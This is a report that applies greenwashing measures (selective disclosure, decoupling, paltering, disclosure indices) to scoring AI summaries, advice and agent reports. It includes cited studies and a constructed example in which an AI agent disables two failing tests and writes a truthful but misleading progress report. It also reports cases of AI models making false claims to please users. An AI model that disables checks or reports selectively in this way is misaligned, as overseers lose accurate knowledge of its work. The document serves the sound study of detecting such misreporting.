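# Using Greenwashing Detection Methods to Evaluate Misleading AI-Generated Communication

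## What greenwashing research measures and how AI outputs can mislead in the same ways

Greenwashing is communication that makes an organisation or product seem better for the environment than it is. In extreme cases it is fraud. Volkswagen, for example, programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and alter the results, while promoting the same cars as eco-friendly. Far more often, a company picks flattering facts, words them generously and leaves out the rest, so a reader who checked each sentence would find little that was false. Researchers in accounting and management have spent decades trying to measure such communication, and people who rely on AI systems for summaries, advice and progress reports face a similar problem.

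In October 2022 the Australian Competition & Consumer Commission reviewed the environmental claims of 247 businesses and had concerns about 57% of the businesses. *Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the share that made misleading claims. That is too strong, because the review was a screening exercise and didn't establish that any particular business had misled consumers. The paper also cites a figure of 40% from an international sweep of about 500 business websites in November 2020. Broader criteria give higher figures. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) cites a 2009 study in which TerraChoice, an environmental marketing firm, found at least one of its "sins" in the claims of 98% of 2,219 products marketed as green. These sins include vagueness and lack of proof as well as outright falsehood.

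*Quantifying firm-level greenwashing* (Lublóy, Keresztúri and Berlinger) reviews 111 studies that quantify greenwashing by individual companies. Most of the measures cover either selective disclosure or decoupling. They usually flag companies that might be greenwashing, because verified cases are scarce. Researchers disagree on whether greenwashing requires an intent to mislead.

### Selective disclosure

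Selective disclosure means reporting favourable or harmless facts while withholding unfavourable ones that matter more. Lyon and Maxwell define greenwash this way, describing it as "telling the truth, but not the whole truth". In one of their examples, the cruise line Royal Caribbean pointed to its advanced wastewater treatment as a sign of environmental progress. It had installed the systems on only 3 of its 26 ships, those that sailed in Alaska, where state law set the strictest standards in the industry.

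Their other main numerical example is a US Department of Energy programme that let electric utilities voluntarily report cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, either for the whole company or project by project. Between 1995 and 2003, participating utilities reported reductions while their actual emissions rose, whereas utilities outside the programme cut their emissions. A participating company could report reductions without inventing any figures by including its successful projects and leaving out its total emissions.

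Lyon and Maxwell sort facts into good news and bad news, whereas Marquis and Toffel (2012), in *When Do Firms Greenwash?*, sort them into large and small. The companies they describe disclose "relatively benign impacts", which creates an impression of openness and masks their true performance. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Work in Progress, 2016), a summary of research on the same practice, describes companies that disclose many inconsequential indicators and withhold the consequential ones. A company that disclosed its paper waste and office lighting but not its smelters would pass a test that required only some admission of bad news, but would fail one that measured how much the disclosed facts mattered.

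Selective disclosure creates an omission, which is a missing fact that the reader needed and the writer had. Silence works even on a careful reader because the reader can't be sure the writer had the fact. Economists had already shown that when disclosure costs nothing and the audience knows the company has the facts, a sceptical audience can force full disclosure by treating each silence as the worst possible news. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the audience doesn't know whether the company has the facts. Each of the company's activities turns out well with probability *r*, and the manager learns the outcome in time with probability *θ* (theta).

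A manager who would announce an activity's success but not its failure may be silent either because they know it failed or because they don't know the result. If the activity succeeds with probability *r* and the manager learns the result with probability *θ*, then by Bayes' rule the probability that it succeeded, given silence, is *r*(1 − *θ*) / (1 − *rθ*). When *r* and *θ* are both one half, this probability is one third. A reader who knew that the manager was informed would put it at zero. A company that knows of a failure therefore benefits from readers' doubt about what it knows, even when those readers reason correctly.

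### Decoupling

Decoupling is a gap between what an organisation or AI system says and what it does. In *The Drivers of Greenwashing*, Delmas and Burbano (2011) define greenwashing as poor environmental performance combined with positive communication about it, which is the definition researchers most often link to decoupling. They classify companies by both performance and communication. Good performers are "vocal green" firms if they talk about their performance and "silent green" firms if they don't. Poor performers that keep quiet are "silent brown" firms, and those that communicate positively about their performance are greenwashing firms.

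A company can enter that last group if its performance slips while its advertising stays the same, or if it starts to present a poor record favorably after keeping quiet about it. One of their cases is General Electric, which advertised its environmental work in its "Ecomagination" campaign while lobbying against new clean-air requirements.

Lublóy and colleagues found that decoupling measures are more widely used than measures of selective disclosure. Under decoupling, they include a definition of greenwashing as symbolic communication about environmental issues without substantial action on them. In this literature, "symbolic" usually describes what a company says and "substantive" what it does, but the terms can also classify statements within a text. A symbolic statement is general and hard to check ("we are committed to a greener future"). A substantive statement contains facts, figures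 or cases that a reader can check ("we closed two coal boilers in March"). Because even poor performers can easily make symbolic statements, researchers treat a high share of them as a warning sign.

Selective disclosure and decoupling overlap, but detecting them takes different evidence. Detecting selective disclosure requires a list of the facts a text should contain. Detecting decoupling requires independent performance data, such as emissions, and a measure of how positive the communication is. Delmas and Burbano simplify performance to good or bad. Lyon and Maxwell allow for a company with several activities and mixed results, so a company that does reasonably well overall can still greenwash by hiding its one serious failure.

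Neither concept quite covers spin, which is wording, order or emphasis that gives a better or worse impression than the facts support. A report can include all the important facts and still spin them, for instance by opening with a page of successes and mentioning an accident only in a subordinate clause near the end.

### How true statements mislead

Psychologists call misleading people with true statements "paltering". *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from lying, where the statement is false, and from passive omission, where the deceiver lets a mistaken belief stand. Suppose a car has failed to start twice in the past year, and a buyer asks whether it has ever had problems. Answering "This car has never had problems" would be a lie. A seller who answers that the car drives smoothly and started last week in freezing weather is paltering, because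 the answer is accurate but only appears to address the question.

Their most useful experiment for this report simulated a face-to-face land sale. Eighty students each played a landowner negotiating with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The students knew that the land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing and more than $60 million for commercial development, and that the buyer's firm built homes. The researchers prompted them to ask whether the buyer planned to develop the land commercially. The buyers did plan to, and some admitted it while others lied. The rest paltered, beginning with "We have only ever developed residential property before."

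After the negotiation, 92% of the sellers who had heard the truth expected commercial development, compared with 8% of those who had heard the palter and 3% of those who had heard the lie. These beliefs affected the prices sellers would accept, which averaged $53.6 million after the truth, $46.5 million after a palter and $45.2 million after a lie. With 80 participants, the study found no statistically significant difference between the palter and lie prices, but this does not show that they are equal. Both were significantly lower than the price after the truth.

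The sellers' trust in the buyer did not differ between the groups until the researchers revealed the buyer's real plan. Sellers then rated truthful buyers 6.0 on a seven-point honesty scale, palterers 3.0 and liars 2.3. Asking readers how much they trust a text, or how satisfied they are with it, is therefore a poor way to find out whether it has misled them, so somebody has to compare the text with the facts.

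One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, later faced allegations of data fabrication in other work. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* records who handled the data for each study in this paper. Three of her four co-authors said she took no part in collecting the data for the land sale, and the fourth did not know. The same three said she was involved in a survey of executives, in which 52% admitted to paltering in at least some of their negotiations, so that figure deserves less weight.

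### What an AI output can be checked against

None of these definitions depends on the environment. Lyon and Maxwell wrote that their analysis applies to any area where people might call incomplete communication hypocritical, and about half of the measures in the review by Lublóy and colleagues also cover companies' social conduct and governance. Applying a measure to AI depends on having a source record, which is the evidence an output is checked against. A company's source record might be its emissions data, while an AI system's varies with the kind of output.

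A summary has the most obvious record to check it against, the documents it summarizes. Anyone can check whether its claims appear in those documents and whether it omits something important. But the person who asked for the summary is unlikely to check, because they wanted to avoid reading the documents.

Advice to a user is harder to assess. An assistant that recommends a pension fund or a washing machine may draw on a product database, web pages or its training data, and evaluators can inspect only some of these sources. The facts that the advice should include also depend on the user. A fund's volatility, for example, matters more to someone retiring next year than to someone aged 25. Advice also usually answers a question, and Rogers and colleagues found in another experiment that people judge a palter more harshly when it answers a direct question.

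An AI agent carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor, and often finishes by reporting on its own work. These reports are the closest parallel to corporate disclosure, because the party that did the work also describes it. The source record is the activity log, which contains the commands the agent ran, the files it changed and the test results it received. Outsiders rarely see a company's internal files, but an agent's operator can often keep the whole log. That weakens the defence from ignorance in Lyon and Maxwell's model, since the log shows whether the agent encountered a failure before it wrote the report. However, if the agent never ran an important check, the log has no entry for it, so a reviewer has to know what to look for.

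### Studies that come close

A limited search of preprints found no study that applies a greenwashing measure directly to AI summaries, advice or agents' reports. Most work that combines the two subjects instead uses AI to detect greenwashing. *DeepGreen* (2025) uses a large language model to look for greenwashing by Chinese companies. *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025) uses several small open models to classify social media adverts as greenwashing or not.

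*Judging It, Washing It* (Chuang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) came nearest to scoring AI text. The researchers took climate disclosures from 100 European companies that had reported to CDP, which collects such reports, but were not on its "A List" of leaders. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrite the disclosures to sound greener. They set no constraints for one set of rewrites, forbade turning plans into achievements for a second, and also fixed the length for a third. They then used the same model as an LLM judge to rate the originals and the rewrites from 1 to 5.

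Every kind of rewrite raised the average score, from 2.96 for the originals to 3.20 with both constraints, 3.52 with the accuracy rule alone and 3.59 with no constraints. One company had stated, in poor English, a target of using 25% less refrigeration gas. The version under the accuracy rule added a commitment to "environmental stewardship" and unspecified efficient technologies. In the unconstrained version, the model made up a claim that the company had already achieved a 10% reduction.

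The judge rated the quality of disclosure on criteria such as specificity, completeness and clarity. Its instructions mentioned greenwashing only to warn it not to be misled. It had no source record, so it could not have detected that the 10% was fictitious. Chuang and colleagues consider the scoring fairly robust because few individual scores rose by much. But the small increases made weak companies hard to tell from leaders. Under the accuracy rule alone, the gap between the two groups' scores fell from 0.17 to 0.03 on the 1-to-5 scale. Some rewrites broke that rule and contained fabrications, so part of the rise reflects false content as well as polish. The result is only an indirect test of greenwashing measures, but it shows that a score for good disclosure can reward text that a greenwashing measure should catch.

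In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) scored AI advice for misleading language, using categories from the philosophy and popular science of bullshit. They used an LLM to detect paltering, weasel words ("studies suggest our product may help"), empty rhetoric and unverified claims. In their example of paltering, an assistant praises a fund's strong historical returns but omits its high risks, which is the same thing as selective disclosure. The categories are hard to apply. Human raters agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (0.03 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement), while the LLM matched the majority of raters in 70% to 90% of cases.

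In a separate test, the researchers had a source record because they controlled what an AI assistant knew about the feature each shopper wanted. The shoppers could see only the product's price. The assistant was Llama-3-8b, a small model from 2024. After training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people like, it claimed that the feature was present in 67.9% of the cases where it had information to the contrary, up from 11.8% before the training. Where it had no information, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. These are false or unsupported claims by an old model, so they are weak evidence of how often current systems palter, or mislead with true statements.

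Liang and colleagues also propose a "Bullshit Index", which is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between the probability that a model assigns to a statement and whether it asserts the statement. An index near 1 means that the model's claims have little to do with what it takes to be true. A consistent liar and a consistent truth-teller both score near 0, but the sign of *r* distinguishes them. Neither the index nor the sign distinguishes a palterer from a truth-teller, because a palterer makes only statements that it rates as true and misleads by what it leaves out.

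### A constructed example

In this invented case, an AI agent has migrated a company's billing software, and a manager must decide whether to deploy the result. Each of ten facts has an invented weight for how much it matters to that decision, and the weights sum to 100. The activity log contains the evidence for all ten facts, so the agent had them available when it wrote its report. The table shows what three alternative reports include.

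| Fact | What the log shows | Weight | Report A | Report B | Report C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Retries can duplicate customer records | 30 | Absent | Absent | Detailed |
| F2 | The agent disabled two of 40 tests after they failed | 25 | Absent | Absent | Detailed |
| F3 | The agent never tested the rollback (the return to the old software) | 15 | Absent | Absent | Detailed |
| F4 | The agent moved 12,000 records | 8 | Specific | Absent | Absent |
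| F5 | Run time fell from 40 to 25 minutes | 5 | Vague | Absent | Absent |
| F6 | All 38 tests that ran passed | 5 | Specific | Absent | Absent |
| F7 | The agent reformatted the code | 2 | Specific | Absent | Absent |
| F8 | The agent updated the documentation | 3 | Vague | Absent | Absent |
| F9 | The agent upgraded two libraries | 4 | Vague | Absent | Absent |
| F10 | The run cost $60 | 3 | Specific | Absent | Absent |

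Report A reads: "I moved 12,000 records to the new billing software, which now runs noticeably faster. All 38 tests that ran passed. I also reformatted the code, improved the documentation and modernised some dependencies. The run cost $60." Every statement in it is true, but the sentence about the tests is a palter. A manager will probably take it to mean that the software passed all its tests, when the agent had switched off the two that failed.

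Report B reads: "The migration task is finished." A generous reader might infer that the records had moved, but the report states none of the ten facts, so it counts as disclosing none. It belongs in the comparison because disclosing nothing avoids any penalty that applies only to selective disclosure. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, activists who punish selective disclosure deter some greenwash but also lead some companies to disclose less. Calamai and colleagues note that such deliberate corporate silence is called greenhushing.

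Report C reads: "When the job retries a failed write, it can create a duplicate customer record. Two of the 40 tests failed, and I disabled both. I never tested the rollback to the old billing software." It leaves out everything that went well, including the faster run time and the 12,000 records. It includes three of the ten facts, compared with seven in Report A, but it is the only report of the three that would give the manager a reason to hold off.

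## Listing what should have been disclosed and scoring what is missing

Counting what is missing from a report requires a list of what it should contain. Accounting researchers use such a list to calculate a disclosure index, which is a score based on how many of the listed items a report contains. Each disclosure item is one fact or topic, such as water use or pending lawsuits. Some indices record only whether an item is present, while others also grade how well the report covers it.

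### Building the list

Hassan (2025), in *Using a disclosure index instrument to quantify attributes of corporate disclosure*, describes building an index of financial disclosure for companies on the Egyptian stock exchange. Hassan started with 115 items, 70 from a checklist by the country's Capital Market Authority and 45 from one by an international research centre. Hassan revised the list after financial analysts gave their views on how useful the items were for investment decisions, and again after looking at what companies actually disclosed.

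Each item also needs a written scoring rule. In one of Hassan's examples, a company counts as disclosing a "green building policy" only if its sustainability report shows that it has taken environmental measures in designing and constructing its buildings. A company's score is its average over the items that apply to it, so a bank doesn't lose points for not reporting on smelting.

Ideally, two coders score the same reports separately, then compare results and settle their differences. Hassan suggests using the correlation between their scores to check reliability, but this can hide disagreement. If one coder always finds two more items than the other, their scores correlate perfectly even though they never give the same total. Reporting how often they agree on individual items, corrected for chance, is more informative.

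Hassan tested the Egyptian index with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when companies that disclose one item tend to disclose the others too. Alpha was between 0.77 and 0.85. A high alpha is reassuring in a measure of general openness, but a company that discloses selectively doesn't fit this pattern, so a list that is good at detecting selective disclosure could well have a low alpha. Scoring is also slow. Hassan took about six months to score 272 observations.

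### From Wiseman's checklist to hard and soft items

Wiseman published one of the earliest environmental indices in 1982. It covered the annual reports of 26 of the largest US companies in environmentally sensitive industries for 1972, 1974 and 1976, according to *Determinants of Environmental Reporting Quality in Malaysia* (Sulaiman, Abdullah and Fatima, 2014).

*An evaluation of environmental disclosures produced in Australian local government annual reports* (Tan, 2001) reproduces Wiseman's 18 items. Five cover the cost and financing of waste-management equipment, two cover present and potential lawsuits, and five cover pollution, including air emissions, water discharges and whether facilities comply with the rules. The other six include recycling and environmental awards. An item scores 3 if the report describes it with figures and 2 if the information is specific but has no figures.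 It scores 1 if the report mentions it only in general terms and 0 if it is absent, so the maximum total is 54.

The total score combines how much a company discloses with how precisely it does so. A company that mentions all 18 items in general terms scores 18, and so does one that gives figures for six items and omits the other 12. On the software migration, Wiseman's scoring gives Report A 14 points out of 30, Report C 7 and Report B 0. Report A scores higher than Report C because it covers more facts and gives figures for three of them.

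Wiseman found that the companies' reporting was vague and incomplete, with few figures, and found no relation between their scores and their environmental performance. But with only 26 companies, a correlation has to reach about 0.39 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a weaker link. *Is environmental disclosure good for the environment?* (Cho, Maurice and colleagues, 2016) cites a later study that applied Wiseman's scoring to 50 companies and also found no link.

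In *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, Clarkson, Li and colleagues (2008) used a new index and got a different result. They took its items from the guidelines of the Global Reporting Initiative, an organisation that sets standards for sustainability reports, and scored only voluntary disclosures. The index separates soft items, such as a stated commitment to the environment, from hard items, which provide objective measures, such as emissions figures, that a poor performer can't honestly copy from a good one.

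Among 191 companies in the five most polluting US industries, those that performed better also disclosed more. Poor performers still disclosed some information. According to Rotman School of Management's *Greenest Companies Disclose the Most*, a summary of the study, companies that disclosed under pressure from bad press tended to give more soft information.

Researchers using the same approach have disagreed about the main finding. Cho and colleagues cite one study of 324 companies in the US electricity industry that also found a positive association, and another of 74 US companies that found a negative one. Clarkson and other co-authors later found a negative association among 51 Australian companies. Cho and colleagues' meta-analysis of the earlier research, covering 2,672 companies, found no association overall.

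Real effects that run in opposite directions can average out to near zero. Good performers have a reason to publish figures that prove their performance, and poor performers have a reason to publish whatever protects their reputation. Either could score high on a disclosure index, so a high score isn't evidence of honesty or greenwashing unless someone also checks performance.

### Combining missing items and vague ones

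Huang and Huang (2020) tried to measure greenwashing more directly, by combining the share of 20 items that a report omits with the share of its disclosures that are vague. The items come from relevant laws, announcements, standards and guidelines. Lublóy and colleagues found ten studies that use this measure or a close variant, all about Chinese companies.

| Theme | Items |
|---|---|
| Governance and structure | Environmental policy and strategy; environmental goals and whether the company met them; environmental regulations and their enforcement; the environmental management body and its work |
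| Process and control | Environmental certification; honours and recognition; investment in environmental protection; training and public welfare activities; research and process innovation |
| Input and output | Energy use; water use; greenhouse gas emissions; exhaust emissions; wastewater; solid waste; other emissions |
| Legal compliance | Compliance with environmental law; risks from environmental policy; the industry's environmental impact; whether a major pollution accident occurred |

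For each item, a coder records whether the report discloses it and, if so, whether the disclosure is symbolic or substantive. This differs from Clarkson and colleagues' approach, where the topic of an item largely decides whether it is hard or soft. Under Huang and Huang's rules, a company's statement about water use can fall into either category, depending on whether it gives something a reader could check. The coder then calculates two percentages and combines them:

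SD = (1 − items disclosed / items required) × 100

EM = (items disclosed symbolically / items disclosed) × 100

Score = √(SD × EM)

SD stands for selective disclosure and EM for expressive manipulation. The name SD is misleading, because SD measures the percentage of required items that are missing, whether they are favourable or not. The final score is the geometric mean of the SD and EM percentages, and a higher score is supposed to mean more greenwashing.

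For the migration reports, the required items are the ten facts. Report A discloses seven, three of them vaguely (the run time, the documentation and the libraries). Its SD is 30, its EM is 3/7 × 100 = 42.9, and its score is √(30 × 42.9) = 35.9.

| | Items disclosed | Symbolic items | SD | EM | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 7 of 10 | 3 | 30 | 42.9 | 35.9 |
| Report B | 0 of 10 | 0 | 100 | Undefined | Undefined |
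| Report C | 3 of 10 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 0 |

Report C leaves out seven items but still gets a perfect score of 0, because its EM is 0 and the formula multiplies SD by EM. The result happens to be fair here, since the seven missing facts matter little, but the score doesn't depend on which facts are missing. If Report A gave the exact run times, named the two libraries and specified what had changed in the documentation, its EM and its score would also fall to 0, even though the manager would still know nothing about the duplicate customer records, the disabled tests or the untested rollback. A company could also score 0 by writing one empty sentence about each of the 20 topics, because its SD would be 0.

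The score can also rise when a report improves. If Report C added "I also improved the documentation," it would disclose four items, one of them vaguely. Its SD would be 60 and its EM 25, so its score would jump from 0 to 38.7, and this harmless remark would make it look worse than Report A. Using an ordinary average instead of a geometric mean would remove the jump from zero, but the original Reports A and C would then score almost the same, at 36.4 and 35.

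Report B discloses nothing, so calculating its EM means dividing by zero, and the formula gives no score. An evaluator who drops such reports fails to penalize them for disclosing nothing. Setting EM to 0 gives Report B a perfect score, and setting it to 100 gives it the worst possible one. Even a small difference in how a coder reads the report can change the result. If a coder decides that "The migration task is finished" vaguely discloses the movement of the records, SD becomes 90, EM becomes 100 and the score is 94.9.

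Coders could also disagree about Report A. A lenient coder might read its sentence "All 38 tests that ran passed" as a vague disclosure that some tests did not run. That reading lowers the score from 35.9 to 31.6, so the report gets a better score because of its most misleading sentence. Coders therefore need a rule for hints before they start. A sensible rule is to count a fact as disclosed only if a reader who doesn't already know it would learn it from the report.

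Lublóy and colleagues raise the further problem with EM that a company may describe an item briefly because the item hardly applies to it. They suggest comparing companies with their peers instead. They also note that the studies using this measure have not published their data, so other researchers can't repeat the scoring.

Later researchers have varied the calculation. Lublóy and colleagues review one example, a study of Chinese companies by Jia and Li (2023), which calculates a company's score as its share of the available soft points minus its share of the available hard points. A company that offers every soft item and no hard ones scores 1. Companies that disclose everything and companies that disclose nothing both score 0, so the measure again does not distinguish full disclosure from silence.

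### Checking reports against earlier promises

It is harder for a company to call a list of expected disclosures unfair if it wrote the list itself. *The Language of Greenwashing* (Nicolodi, Paterlini and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to European companies that issue green bonds, which raise money for environmental projects. Issuers usually declare which of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals the money will support, such as clean water or affordable clean energy. The researchers searched 898 later reports from 195 issuers for keywords associated with those goals.

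Their omission index is 1 − (goals found / goals declared). If an issuer declared four goals and its report contains keywords for only three, the index is 0.25. The index measures the same thing as SD, but uses a list that each issuer fixed before writing the report.

Reports that devoted more of their sentences to the goals omitted fewer of them. This is partly automatic, because the same keyword dictionary identifies both the sentences and the goals. When the share of environmental sentences emphasising opportunities was ten percentage points higher, the omission index tended to be about 0.03 higher. The overall amount of environmental content had no clear relationship with omission. These associations don't establish that companies used upbeat language to cover the gaps.

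Nicolodi and colleagues did not test the omission index against accusations of greenwashing, but they did test a separate score based on the number of opportunity-oriented sentences. This score was higher among issuers facing accusations, but the association was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for each issuer's size and its rating for environmental, social and governance performance. They propose that regulators use both scores as alerts to help decide where to look.

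The keyword search can show that a report mentions clean water, but not whether the company met its target or is merely repeating it. Companies also seldom promise in advance to discuss their accidents, so an index built from promises can detect an issuer that quietly drops a commitment but will miss any harm the issuer never promised to report.

An evaluator could use an AI agent's plan in the same way, although this proposal is untested. Suppose the migration agent had planned to move the records, run the tests, test the rollback and update the documentation. Report A mentions all of these except the rollback, so its omission index is 0.25. Identifying that omission is useful, but a keyword search would count the tests as covered even though the agent disabled two of them. It would also miss the duplicate records, because they were never in the plan.

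### Where a list for an AI output can come from

Two people who haven't seen a summary can read its source documents, each list the facts a reader would need, and report how often they chose the same ones. A language model could draft the list more cheaply, but if it also wrote the summary, it may overlook the same facts both times, which would make the summary look complete.

When an AI gives advice, evaluators often ask experts to list what the answer should include. AI researchers call these lists rubrics and already use them widely. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in May 2025, uses rubrics that 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 conversations about health. The rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points, and about 39% of them concern the completeness of the answer. A criterion might require the answer to mention a symptom that calls for emergency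 care. An LLM judge decides which criteria an answer meets.

OpenAI compared the assessments of its judge, GPT-4.1, with physicians' assessments of the same answers. Agreement was 0.71 on macro F1, a measure that gives equal weight to criteria met and criteria missed and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The judge did better than the average physician in five of the test's seven themes. It is accurate enough to be useful for comparing models over thousands of answers, but not to settle whether a single answer left out a particular fact, so a person should check any omission that has serious consequences.

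HealthBench also doesn't measure exactly omission, because a model that doesn't know about a warning sign loses the same points as one that knows about it and leaves it out. An evaluator needs a source record to tell the two apart. OpenAI did not take its rubrics from greenwashing research, so while HealthBench shows that an LLM can score AI outputs against lists of required content, nobody has shown that SD or EM works on AI outputs.

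The best source of items for an agent's report is the decision its reader has to make. Hassan similarly asked financial analysts what information they found useful for investing. In the migration example, an evaluator would ask the manager which facts could change the decision to deploy the software. The duplicate records, the disabled tests and the untested rollback all could, but the reformatted code probably could not.

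The evaluator can write such a list before the agent starts work by phrasing items in terms of whether something happened, as Huang and Huang did for accidents. Their item is whether a major pollution accident occurred, so a company that had none can satisfy it by saying so. An item for agents could be whether the agent disabled any tests. The correct answer is then in the activity log, and a report that doesn't mention tests fails the item even if they all passed. This phrasing also covers checks that the agent never ran.

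### How a bad list distorts the score

A generic list is the easiest to obtain but often the least suitable. Wiseman's list for industrial companies did not fit the 100 Australian local governments whose annual reports Tan scored, so Tan dropped five items, including air emissions and water discharges, and added two, on waste-management performance and environmental objectives. Lublóy and colleagues similarly criticize Huang and Huang's 20 items for being the same for every industry. A generic checklist for software projects would have the same weakness. It might include cost, documentation and code style, all of which Report A mentions, but have no item for a defect that duplicates customer records.

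Changing the mix of items on the list can even reverse the ranking of the same two reports. Seven of the ten facts in the migration example are good news or routine, so Report A covers more of the list than Report C. If the list contained only the three facts that matter most to the manager, Report A's SD would rise from 30 to 100 and Report C's would fall from 70 to 0.

Equal weights cause much of this trouble. On Huang and Huang's list, hiding a major pollution accident adds 5 points to a company's SD, the same as failing to mention its environmental honours. The score also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the list. If the evaluator listed the two upgraded libraries separately, Report A would cover eight of 11 items and its SD would fall to 27.3. Weighting the items by importance addresses both problems, if someone can justify the weights.

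A list written or revised after seeing the outputs is harder to spot, because it may look reasonable. Tan dropped air and water partly because local governments don't usually report on them, which could be because these topics are irrelevant to them or because they habitually leave them out. Hassan revises the list against companies' actual disclosures, which carries the same risk. This makes sense for comparing how much companies disclose, since an item that nobody discloses can't separate one company from another. But for measuring omission, an item that everybody leaves out may be the most important one on the list.

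With AI outputs, it is more tempting to read the report before listing what it should contain, because an evaluator can generate one in seconds. Someone who reads Report A first has records, run times and passing tests in mind, and is less likely to ask about the rollback. A hostile evaluator can make the opposite mistake and list too much, because every report leaves something out. The evaluator should therefore write the list from the task, the reader's decision and the source record, and save it before opening the output. If reading the output then reveals an important gap in the list, the evaluator can add the missing item and publish the score with and without it.

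## Weighting omissions by their importance

Instead of weighting every item equally, one can compare how many facts a company discloses with how much those facts matter. Marquis and Toffel proposed such a measure in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, and published the final version with Zhou in 2016.

### How the measure works

The items are environmental indicators, such as tons of arsenic released into water. An indicator's importance is the estimated cost of the damage it represents.

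Selective disclosure magnitude = (indicators disclosed / relevant indicators) − (damage cost of disclosed indicators / damage cost of all relevant indicators)

A positive score means the company has disclosed mostly its less harmful impacts. Both ratios come from Trucost, which sells estimates of businesses' environmental impact. Trucost divides a company's revenue among 464 industries and uses pollution registers and economic models to work out which of more than 700 indicators are relevant to those industries. An indicator counts as disclosed only if the company publishes a figure for its worldwide operations, so admitting to releasing arsenic without giving the amount doesn't count.

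To price the damage, Trucost estimates how much of each pollutant an industry emits, and how much of each resource it uses, per dollar of revenue. It multiplies these rates by the company's revenue, then by a cost per unit taken from academic research. The cost for greenhouse gases was $31 a ton. This method lets Trucost weight a figure that the company never published. But the estimate starts from typical rates for the industry, so it may be wrong for an unusually clean or dirty company.

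Marquis and Toffel illustrate the calculation with a hypothetical railroad that has 27 relevant indicators and discloses 22 of them, or 81%. Those 22 account for only 51% of its environmental damage, and the five it omits, which might include methane and ammonia, account for the rest. Its score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30.

In theory, scores run from almost −1 to almost +1. In another of their examples, one of a company's 100 indicators represents 10,000 times as much damage as each of the others. The company scores +0.98 if it discloses everything except that indicator, and −0.98 if it discloses only that indicator.

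Each disclosed item changes the score by 1 divided by the number of relevant items, minus the item's share of the total importance. Disclosing an item therefore raises the score if the item is less important than average and lowers it if the item is more important. A steelmaker that publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions, which cause most of its environmental damage, gets a very negative score even though it withholds everything else.

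### Why the worst polluters scored lower

Marquis and Toffel calculated the score for 4,750 listed companies based in 45 countries, using data from 2004 to 2007. Scores ranged from −0.94 to 0.63 and averaged −0.10, so the typical company disclosed a larger share of its damage than of its indicators. One likely reason is that companies commonly publish their greenhouse gas emissions, which make up a large part of the damage.

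The main finding was that companies that did more environmental damage disclosed less selectively. When a company's environmental performance was one standard deviation worse, its selective disclosure score was about 0.10 lower, or nearly half a standard deviation. Marquis and Toffel's explanation is that activists and journalists watch heavy polluters closely, and being caught misleading people can badly damage these companies' reputations.

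Some of their other results fit this explanation. The link between damage and less selective disclosure was stronger in countries with more environmental campaign groups per person, and in those with stronger civil liberties and political rights. However, neither factor had a detectable effect on companies in general.

Part of the main finding could also result from how the score is calculated. The study measures performance by the total cost of a company's damage, which comes from the same Trucost model as the weights. Suppose a power company and a bank each have 20 relevant indicators, and each publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions. If those emissions make up 90% of the power company's damage and 40% of the bank's, the power company scores −0.85 and the bank −0.35, although both disclosed the same indicator. The study controls for broad industry groups, which removes some of this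 effect, but not the part that comes from differences between companies in the same group.

The score also can't reveal motives. Marquis and Toffel acknowledge that some companies may disclose selectively by accident, because managers have limited attention.

### Scoring the migration reports

The ten facts in the migration example already have weights, which total 100 points. Report A discloses seven facts that together are worth 30 points, and Report C discloses three that together are worth 70.

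| | Share of facts disclosed | Share of importance disclosed | Selective disclosure magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 0.70 | 0.30 | +0.40 |
| Report B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Report C | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.40 |

Report A now scores clearly worse than Report C, as it should for a manager deciding whether to deploy the software. The score is also more stable than Huang and Huang's. Adding "I also improved the documentation" to Report C moves it only from −0.40 to −0.33, whereas the same sentence raised Huang and Huang's score from 0 to 38.7 out of 100.

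The score depends heavily on the weights. If the duplicate records, the disabled tests and the untested rollback (F1 to F3) had 45 points instead of 70, and the other seven facts had 55, Report A would score 0.70 − 0.55 = +0.15. With equal weights it would score 0, because those seven facts would have 70% of the total weight.

In general, if F1 to F3 carry a share *w* of the total, Report A scores *w* − 0.30 and Report C scores 0.30 − *w*. Report A is therefore more selective whenever those three facts matter more than three average ones. An evaluator would find it much easier to defend the judgment that they matter more than average than the claim that they are worth exactly 70 points.

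Weighting only partly solves the problem of how finely to divide the list, because the first ratio still counts items. For example, listing the two upgraded libraries separately, with the same combined weight, raises Report A's score from +0.40 to +0.43.

The rule for vague statements matters more. If the evaluator requires specifics, as Trucost does, and rejects Report A's remarks about speed, documentation and libraries, the report counts as disclosing four facts worth 18 points and scores +0.22. This stricter standard makes the report look less selective because the vague remarks were about minor facts.

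A report can also score 0 despite a serious omission. A version of Report A could disclose the duplicate records and the untested rollback, leave out the reformatting and the documentation, and still omit the disabled tests. It would disclose seven facts worth 70 points, so it would score 0. Marquis and Toffel treat a score of 0 as a lack of misrepresentation, but here leaving out two trivial facts offsets the concealment of a serious one.

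### Silence and greenhushing

Report B also scores 0, as would a report that disclosed all ten facts. Marquis and Toffel knew that readers might treat disclosing nothing differently from disclosing everything, so they repeated their analysis without the companies that disclosed nothing and got nearly identical results. This is good evidence that those companies did not produce the main finding, but it doesn't show how to score a report that discloses nothing.

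The problem matters more now that some companies are greenhushing, or keeping quiet about their environmental efforts, even genuine ones. They may want to avoid accusations of greenwashing or stay out of political fights. Font, Elgammal and Lamond found in 2017 that rural tourism businesses in England's Peak District mentioned only 30% of their sustainability measures online. If many companies stopped publishing selective reports and published nothing instead, their scores would all move to 0, and the change would look like progress.

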